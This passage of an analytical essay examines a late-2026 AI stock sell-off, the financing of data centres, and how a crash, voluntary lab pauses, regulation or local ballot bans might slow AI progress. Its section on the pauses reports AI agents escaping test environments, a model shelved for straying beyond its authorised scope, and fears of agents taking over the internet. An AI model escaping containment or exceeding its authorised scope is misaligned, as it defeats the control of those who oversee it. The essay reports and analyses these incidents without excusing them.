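The last column helps separate AI from everything else, because few companies in the Russell 2000 have much to do with AI. By 6 November the Nasdaq had fallen about eight percentage points further than the Russell, and the gap stayed close to that through 3 December. The mid-November plunge and the rebound after it moved the share prices of small companies nearly as much as those of large technology companies. So most of the loss specific to technology came before Huang resigned, and his return did not reverse it.

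This is a rough way to separate the causes, because a small firm that makes cooling equipment may also depend on data centres, and AI spending has supported the whole economy. But by this method, Nvidia's scandal is a poor explanation for the lasting part of the fall.

Interest rates don't explain that part well either. When government bonds pay more, investors usually pay less for shares. But ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.28% on the day shares peaked, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Climb To Record Highs As Treasury Yields Ease* (2026), and only 4.93% on 20 November, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Plummet To Seven-Month Lows As Anthropic Plunges* (2026). Frightened investors pushed the yield down that Friday by buying bonds, but it had already been below its 5.28% level the day before. The outlook for short-term rates did worsen. In early October traders saw a one-in-five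 chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate at its next meeting. By 20 November they regarded a rise in December as nearly certain, which probably contributed to the losses shared by all kinds of companies.

That leaves the costs and politics of AI. Weekly figures can't separate the two, because Alphabet's bad day and the elections were less than a week apart.

### What counts as a crash

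Economists have a useful threshold. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the industry's shares then fell by 40% or more within the next two years. They found 40 such booms between 1926 and 2014, of which 21 ended in a crash. (The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can recognise a bubble in advance. They agreed with him that returns after a boom were not unusually low on average, but found that the danger of a crash was much higher.)

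The Nasdaq's 18% fall is less than half of what they would call a crash. Chip shares, one part of the AI trade, had crashed or come very close by the end of autumn. According to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Fakti, the semiconductor sector doubled and then lost 43%, while CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose more than fourfold and then fell back roughly to its flotation price. The Journal's James Mackintosh called this a burst "mini-bubble" around data centres and their suppliers, and thought it impossible to say yet whether the larger AI boom would follow. Chip shares have since recovered some of that loss.

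### Spending ahead of cash

The economic dispute is about whether AI will earn enough to pay for the data centres. Ma reports projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The *Financial Stability Review* published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in November 2026 cites forecasts that America's largest technology firms will invest about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

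For years the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, paid for new data centres out of their own earnings. The ECB found that in 2026 free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending, turned negative for most of them. Microsoft's was still positive in the autumn. A company can report a healthy profit while its free cash flow is negative, because its accounts spread the cost of a data centre over several years.

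The hyperscalers are borrowing to fill the gap. They have issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market this year, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the review. Investors have begun to demand higher interest from them than from other companies with the same credit rating. The ECB also objects that many of these debts will outlast the useful life of the chips they pay for.

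Much larger sums do not appear as debt. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* explains that the ECB counted $4.5 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheets of eight American firms. These are promises to pay for data centres, cloud services and chips. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease only once it can use the building, so until then the commitment appears only in a footnote. The Federal Reserve's own count at seven of the same firms came to more than $3 trillion.

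"Hidden debt" is a bit strong for commitments that companies disclose in their filings, and a company that promises to rent a building also gets to use it. The eight firms include both buyers and sellers, so some of the money would presumably pass between them. But the payments fall due whether or not the firms find customers, which is why the central banks worry about them.

A hyperscaler can end its cash shortage at any time by building less, so the largest companies are unlikely to go bankrupt but fairly likely to cut spending. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest providers of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months (Stringham, 2026, *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*).

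### Money that comes back to the supplier

Some of the spending is circular. A chipmaker invests in an AI developer, and the developer uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. A $10 billion investment spent this way would add $10 billion to the chipmaker's revenue, although nobody outside the two companies had paid for anything. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, counted over $100 billion of stakes that hyperscalers and chipmakers hold in AI developers and cloud start-ups.

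Circular finance has helped capabilities so far, because the developer in such a deal gets real chips on which it can train a model. The danger is that it ties the companies' fortunes together. Nvidia has guaranteed the debts of neoclouds, young companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. The scandal had nothing to do with CoreWeave's business, but when Huang left, investors feared that Nvidia would stop guaranteeing such debts, and when he returned, CoreWeave's shares jumped 24%, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia has since promised to be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

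Even an ordinary sale makes the industry look more profitable while spending is rising. If Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips, it records all the revenue this year, while a buyer that writes the chips off over five years records only $2 billion of the cost. Shares in S&P 500 companies now seem cheap at about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023, but those earnings depend partly on the boom. If hyperscalers stopped buying, chipmakers would lose the revenue at once, and the buyers would go on recording the cost of old purchases for years.

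### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, have real customers, and their revenue has grown very fast. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the combined total is about $135 billion a year. That is a small fraction of the five companies' capital spending, but that spending also pays for many services unrelated to either developer.

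None of these is an audited figure. An annualised figure takes the revenue of a recent month or quarter and multiplies it up to a year, so it exceeds what a growing company has actually received in the past twelve months. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence, and Ma notes that it showed cash flow turning positive in the first half of 2026. A prospectus has to include audited accounts for past years, but half-year figures in it are usually unaudited. The same goes for Nvidia's quarterly results, which auditors review less thoroughly than its annual accounts. In November there were also reports that the American markets regulator was looking into how Nvidia keeps its books. For most of these companies, audited figures for 2026 will not appear until early 2027, and the forecasts to 2030 are nobody's accounts at all. (Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX, which made less than $20 billion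 last year, could be earning at an annual rate of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*.)

Sceptics have the stronger case on how little anyone can verify, but the weaker case on demand, because circular deals between suppliers could not by themselves produce revenue on the scale that Anthropic and OpenAI report. Whether growing revenue will also pay for the data centres depends on prices and costs several years from now, which neither side knows.

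### From share prices to capabilities

For a crash to slow AI progress, it has to pass through several steps, and companies have some protection at each one.

Falling share prices first make it more expensive for companies to raise money. A company that issues new shares gets less for them, and lenders demand more interest, sometimes within days. A strong company can afford the extra interest. If Meta borrowed $100 billion at an interest rate one percentage point higher, it would pay another $1 billion a year, compared with planned capital spending of up to $145 billion this year. In late October, Meta was also planning to raise $95 billion from shareholders, and Microsoft had just raised $25 billion from a bond sale. Even after the worst week, Amazon set out to borrow another $13 billion. Neoclouds have much less protection, and Ma reports that their borrowing costs have soared.

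Higher borrowing costs then lead companies to postpone or cancel data centres. This takes months, because companies rarely abandon half-finished buildings, and the shortfall in capacity appears only a year or two later, when the new data centres would have opened. The commitments that worry central banks also soften the effect. A hyperscaler with a take-or-pay contract must pay for computing power whether or not it uses it, so it has a strong reason to use it.

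With fewer new data centres, developers eventually have to train on less computing power than they had planned. They can still protect the largest training runs by taking chips from other work. Experiments took an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the company could have doubled the compute for its final training runs by cutting experiments by a ninth. Developers can't repeat this many times, and better methods come from experiments. If neoclouds failed, developers could also buy their chips cheaply.

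Finally, smaller training runs have to produce weaker models than larger ones would have. Better algorithms offset part of the loss. Models released in the next few months will use chips that developers have already installed, so if hyperscalers cut their orders in early 2027, the cut would probably affect new models in 2028. Good scores in spring 2027 would therefore not be evidence that the sell-off was harmless.

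A developer that ran out of cash could fall behind much sooner. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, points out that software companies survived the 2022 downturn by laying off staff, but AI start-ups have few staff and spend nearly everything on chips. They can't wait out a downturn without stopping work. This is a serious threat to small companies but a mild one to Anthropic, which raised its $91 billion in the same week the Nasdaq lost a tenth of its value. OpenAI still depends on outside investors, so it would be the more important case to watch.

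The steps can also reinforce one another. Fewer data centres mean fewer orders for chipmakers, whose revenue and share prices fall, which makes raising money even more expensive. Axios, as reported by Fakti, compares up to $7 trillion of infrastructure investment by 2030 with forecasts of at most $3.6 trillion in revenue from it. If lenders came to believe those figures, they might stop lending to some companies at any interest rate, and the buffers above would not last long.

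### If spending stays flat

The growth of training compute has three parts: more money spent on chips for the largest run, more computing per dollar, and longer runs. No public figure splits them reliably, so the values here are illustrative, chosen to multiply to the recent pace of about 4.5-fold a year:

2.5 (spending) × 1.5 (cheaper computing) × 1.2 (longer runs) = 4.5

If spending stops growing, what remains is 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8-fold a year. In the formula that Cunningham and colleagues use, with algorithms still becoming three times as efficient each year, the Epoch index would then rise by

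6.5 × ln(3 × 1.8) ≈ 11 points a year,

compared with 17 when spending grows 2.5-fold. By the rule of thumb that time horizons double with every five points, the doubling time would stretch from three and a half months to about five and a half. That is a marked slowdown, but most people outside the field would hardly notice it.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a model that takes a year to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Without growth in run length, the gain is about 10 points. The assumption about algorithms matters far more. If algorithmic efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year when developers can't afford larger experiments, the gain drops to 6.5 × ln(1.5 × 1.5), or about 5 points.

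The index would come close to a stall if the money behind the largest run halved in a year, runs got no longer, and algorithms improved only 1.5-fold. It would then rise by 6.5 × ln(0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), which is less than one point. Spending would have to halve again the next year to keep growth that low. A crash could therefore cause a stall, but only if it was deep and also damaged research, and the stall would last only if spending kept shrinking.

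The example is harsh in holding constant the value of the chips in the largest run, because companies that merely stop increasing their purchases still add to the chips they own. If purchases have doubled every year and chips last five years, a company that then buys the same amount every year will own 48% more chips, by value, after one year and a further 30% more the year after. Lower prices would help too. Cahn recalls that memory makers profited from enormous price increases in the first half of 2026. If weaker demand cut the price of AI hardware by a fifth, the same budget would buy a quarter more.

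Spending could also stop growing without a crash. The projection of $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030 is flat, and it comes from people who don't expect a crash. Unless the largest training runs take a growing share of that money, the growth in compute that comes from higher spending will fade in a few years, whatever happens to stock prices.

### Marcus, Cahn and Newsweek

Gary Marcus reads the sell-off as the bursting of the bubble he had warned about. He has a good case for data centres and chip shares. His case is so far weaker for the companies that make the models, since Anthropic was worth a third more in early December than when it floated. His prediction that profits will be scarce could still come true for these companies, because a share price reflects only what buyers expect.

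David Cahn, who invests in young AI companies, also thinks infrastructure spending had become unsustainable, and he expects market losses to get worse. But he argues that "CapEx and AI are not the same thing" and that investors have confused the two. In the same months, he saw AI become good at designing circuit boards and chips, and he describes companies whose products improve as soon as they plug in the newest model. He claims to see such data six months to a year before the wider market. Readers can't check that, and he has money in companies that would gain from cheap computing.

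He is right about existing models. A circuit designer could still use Claude next year even if nobody built another data centre, and a glut of computing power would make it cheaper. His distinction works less well for future models, because developers train them on the chips that the spending buys.

In the Newsweek analysis *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) thinks the fall reflects a judgement about how companies pay for AI rather than about AI itself, and that the industry needs the discipline. Companies that have to justify each data centre may put more money into uses that pay for themselves. The investor Richard Saperstein told Reuters that slower spending would "extend the cycle over a longer time period". Ed Yardeni, a Wall Street strategist, told clients in October that limits on money, power and political patience were healthy for the boom. Slower building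 might also annoy fewer voters, since data centres push up household electricity bills.

This is the most realist of the three readings, and it fits the evidence reasonably well. But it assumes that investors will cut the wasteful projects first, when they may instead cut whatever takes longest to pay off, which could include the research. Croucher's argument also depends on the downturn remaining a correction. If companies start to miss debt payments, discipline will turn into "much deeper damage".

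So far there is little sign of that, and the banks look fairly safe. UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area* reports that euro-area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain by June, which is small compared with the sums above. The ECB worries more about investment funds and other lenders with thinner reserves. In the Federal Reserve's November report, 87% of its contacts in finance named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May, according to Dagens PS's *Festen slut enligt ECB* (2026).

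### After the dot-com crash

Optimists often compare AI with the internet. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq lost 78% of its value, and hundreds of internet companies closed. But the number of internet users worldwide grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Sundar Pichai of Google told the BBC last year that there had clearly been a lot of excess investment in the internet, but that nobody would now question how profound it was. He expects the same of AI.

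The telecom companies of that time are a closer match than the websites. They borrowed heavily to lay cable for traffic that had not yet arrived. Croucher cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond on how their spending soared and many bankruptcies followed. Demand eventually caught up, and the cables' new owners profited.

Optical cable laid in 2000 was still useful fifteen years later, but by the early 2030s an AI chip bought in 2026 will probably not be worth the electricity it uses. Whoever buys a failed AI company's chips will therefore have to use them quickly. The buildings and grid connections will last much longer. They are also among the hardest things to get, so a crash might leave the next generation of developers with some of what they need most.

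The comparison also shows that adoption can survive a crash, but it doesn't show that frontier models would keep improving. Internet users in 2002 needed only the existing websites and cables, and got more out of them as other people joined. Frontier models, however, have improved largely because each generation used several times more computing power than the last. After a crash as deep as that of 2000, hundreds of millions of people could use AI more every year while the best models improved at half their former pace.

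In the AI winters it was roughly the reverse. Firms gave up expert systems as funding fell, but researchers carried on because an ordinary workstation was enough for their work. Nobody can train a frontier model on one, so a long loss of funding would do more direct harm to frontier research now than it did in 1988. But customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year, and if they continue, the developers can finance a good deal of research without the stock market. If the customers leave as well, because the models have stopped getting better or were never worth what they cost, a crash would start to look like the winter of the 1980s.

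## Slowdowns by choice

A crash would slow developers who wanted to go faster, but in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to hold work back while they still had the money and chips to continue. By early December these interruptions had been too short to show on any chart of progress. But leaders at both companies were asking for longer ones, and voters in dozens of American towns had turned against data centres.

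### What the two companies stopped

The pauses of August and September followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments or acted outside their instructions. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

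OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering both training and internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But the company disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders had no way of knowing for three weeks.

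OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). By the third week of November, outsiders were comparing the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best model. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

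Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its safety work by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

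| What stopped | How long | State in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deployment-focused reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | Resumed |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 followed |
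| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks in summer | No end date announced |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | On hold until January |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | No fixed length | On hold |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, 11 days of progress comes to about 0.4 points and six weeks to about 1.6, both less than Epoch's margin of error for a single model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that Anthropic has continued its smaller research projects, so the real loss is probably smaller than these figures.

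Also, one company's pause slows the frontier only if no rival catches up during it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI is level with Anthropic on the Epoch index, so the best available model could keep improving on schedule even if Anthropic stopped all work.

The pause in releases could have a larger effect on what outsiders see, since Anthropic's public scores will stay flat while it withholds its next models.

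### From an employees' letter to a speed limit

Employees of AI laboratories have called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI widely fear that internal models are advancing too fast to be safely released or trained further, according to Axios reporting republished in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

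In September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and adopted its phrase. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with other governments, including China's. He thought an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

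Companies can't simply agree to slow down, because American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei therefore wants governments to allow limited exemptions for safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Even if every developer matched Anthropic's six-week delay, the world would gain only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two he is asking for.

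Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to slow it down. He asks for risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or use them internally, compulsory outside testing, and embedded evaluators. He would also let regulators block models that reach a given level of capability without meeting the safety standards for that level. His most specific proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

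On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a ceiling, based partly on perplexity, and not cross it until researchers can monitor AI behaviour better. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki didn't specify the ceiling or when it would apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

A limit on perplexity would not reliably limit capability. Exame points out that developers measure perplexity on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after initial training. Much of the recent progress has come from that later training. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. His plan could still produce something close to a stall by choice, because a ceiling stays in place until researchers meet the condition for lifting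 it.

The two men also disagree about why progress sped up. Amodei credits AI's own contribution, while Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If Pachocki is right about his company, a rule against using new models in research would slow OpenAI less than it would slow Anthropic.

### What a 90-day wait would cost

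The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of the effect of Amodei's waiting period. They put the gain in research productivity at about 9% for each point on the Epoch index. If the index rises 14 points a year, researchers who have to wait 90 days are using a model that is

14 × 90/365 ≈ 3.5 points

weaker than the newest one. Their productivity is then lower by a factor of 1.09^3.5, or about 1.35, which is a loss of 26%. For 60 days the loss is 18%, and for Anthropic's 14 days it is between 4% and 5%. Progress would slow by less than these figures suggest, because it also depends on chips, and the rule leaves those alone. The estimate also assumes that staff would otherwise start using each new model on the day its training ended.

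The lost productivity grows with the speed of progress. If models improved at twice that pace, a 90-day wait would leave researchers seven points behind and cut their productivity by about 45%. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits, since the rule slows research only a little when progress is slow and much more if the research feedback loop accelerates. But a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, each too small to trigger it, so the agency in charge would have to add the steps together.

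Some critics think even this is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). From the other side, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says nothing about who would watch the regulators, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules. Both complaints have some merit, but if the rules applied only to frontier developers, most start-ups would not have to follow them.

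### The White House and China

President Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in September. But that month he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies. He called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it, and it relies on the companies to regulate themselves, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* explains.

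Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want an AI safety bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. A compulsory waiting period therefore looks unlikely before 2029, though another serious incident could change Trump's mind.

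The usual argument against any slowdown is that China would not slow down too. Nvidia's Huang told Congress in December that America "must win the global AI competition", according to the Los Angeles Times. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, and a 90-day delay between a quarter and a half.

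This is a strong reason for America not to pause alone for years, but a much weaker reason not to delay by weeks. Amodei would protect America's lead by keeping advanced chips from China. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says and doubts that Chinese developers would advance the frontier far by themselves. He also points out that the argument applies only to a one-sided pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that everyone joined. Amodei's other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, suggest that he would not.

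### The votes against data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on local measures about data centres. The industry lost 40 of 41, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Other counts differ because trackers included different measures and some towns reported late. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* lists 45 measures. By the next morning, 33 restrictions had passed, six more were ahead and five had no results yet. The industry's clear win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects.

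The measures vary considerably in strength. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for outright bans by margins of about three to one. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless another public vote reverses it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Elsewhere voters approved temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use, or a rule that officials must ask the public first.

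Local bans have delayed little so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 of them across the country, but only three delayed projects, with a combined 2.3 gigawatts. It expects 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027, though it doesn't say where these figures come from. If the delayed projects belonged to that total, they would be about 6% of it. Suppose the largest training runs shrank by the same share. In the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues, the index would lose

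6.5 × ln(1/0.94) ≈ 0.4 points,

or about ten days of progress. If opponents blocked a quarter of the planned capacity, the loss would be about seven weeks, and if they blocked half, about four months. Each of these is a single delay, which would be repeated only if the blocked share kept growing. The estimates leave out the damage to algorithmic research, so the true loss could be larger.

If one town rejects a data center, the developer can usually build in another, but a statewide ban would be harder to avoid. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium. It also cites a poll in which 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and caps on the power of the largest sites.

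Such caps, like long waits for a grid connection, would favour small data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays. Matching Colossus 2 would take more than thirty such sites. Small sites are good enough for answering customers' questions, but spreading one large training run across so many would be harder. Restrictions on power could therefore slow frontier progress more than everyday use.

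State laws on the models themselves require less. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Like California's earlier SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it sets no limit on training. These laws are likely to give companies more paperwork rather than delay them by months. They could matter more later if legislators respond to the incident reports with stricter laws.

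### Three readings of the same pauses

Accelerationists see the pauses as evidence of how strong the models have become, since nobody needs to restrain a system that can't do much. This explains why the calls to pause came from inside the companies, and why they came in the year METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. But the stated reasons are more about control and security than ability. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A weaker model can also exceed its limits, and a company would be right to hold it back too.

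Sceptics suspect marketing, because a product that its maker calls too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Amodei's second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose almost 16% that day, according to ABC News. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in the month, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so a break from releases would do its business little harm at first. A one-day rise doesn't prove a motive, though, especially when AI shares in general were recovering. The marketing explanation also fits poorly with the expense of moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of the dozens Anthropic had already moved, which Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

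Sceptics also suspect that labs cite safety to cover up weak results. This fits OpenAI poorly, since the next version of Astra reached the top of the Epoch index within weeks. Anthropic has not started the initial training of its next model, so it has no disappointing finished model to hide, but outsiders can't rule out that its smaller experiments went badly.

Realists can point to local ballots, where voters have used what power they have. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel found the public has had little say in how AI is built. Evaluators have also run into ordinary institutional trouble. Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected most of the delay to come after invention, in hospitals and offices. A developer that postpones its own training run delays invention itself, which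 one would not have predicted from their argument.

### How to tell the readings apart

GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good model to test. OpenAI has replaced it, so the company has less commercial reason to keep it from outsiders. METR or another evaluator could give it the same tasks as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and record how well it did and how often it went beyond its instructions. If it was clearly stronger than GPT-6 Astra and went beyond its instructions more often, that would support the accelerationist reading. If it was no stronger, OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to drop it. If it behaved as well as the models OpenAI did release, that would cast doubt on the safety explanation. The evaluators would need to confirm that they had the original version, not one OpenAI had since repaired.

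Companies could make later decisions easier to judge by publishing their conditions in advance. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if its safety work falls short in January, but it has not announced a measure that outsiders could check. If it announced one in December and then kept waiting because it had missed the target, while Google and OpenAI released stronger models, it would be hard to maintain that the delay was marketing. Evaluators inside the company could also check how it used its chips during the delay. Safety experiments would support Amodei's account, but if the chips went to improving existing models, the company would have changed the order of its work more than its pace.

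The realist reading needs a different test, because voters can block the next data centre even when a model is strong and its maker enjoys the publicity. The test would be to record the cause of every delay of more than a month at the leading developers in 2027. If permits, courts and legal waiting periods caused most of them, realists could fairly say that institutions had begun to slow invention as well as adoption.
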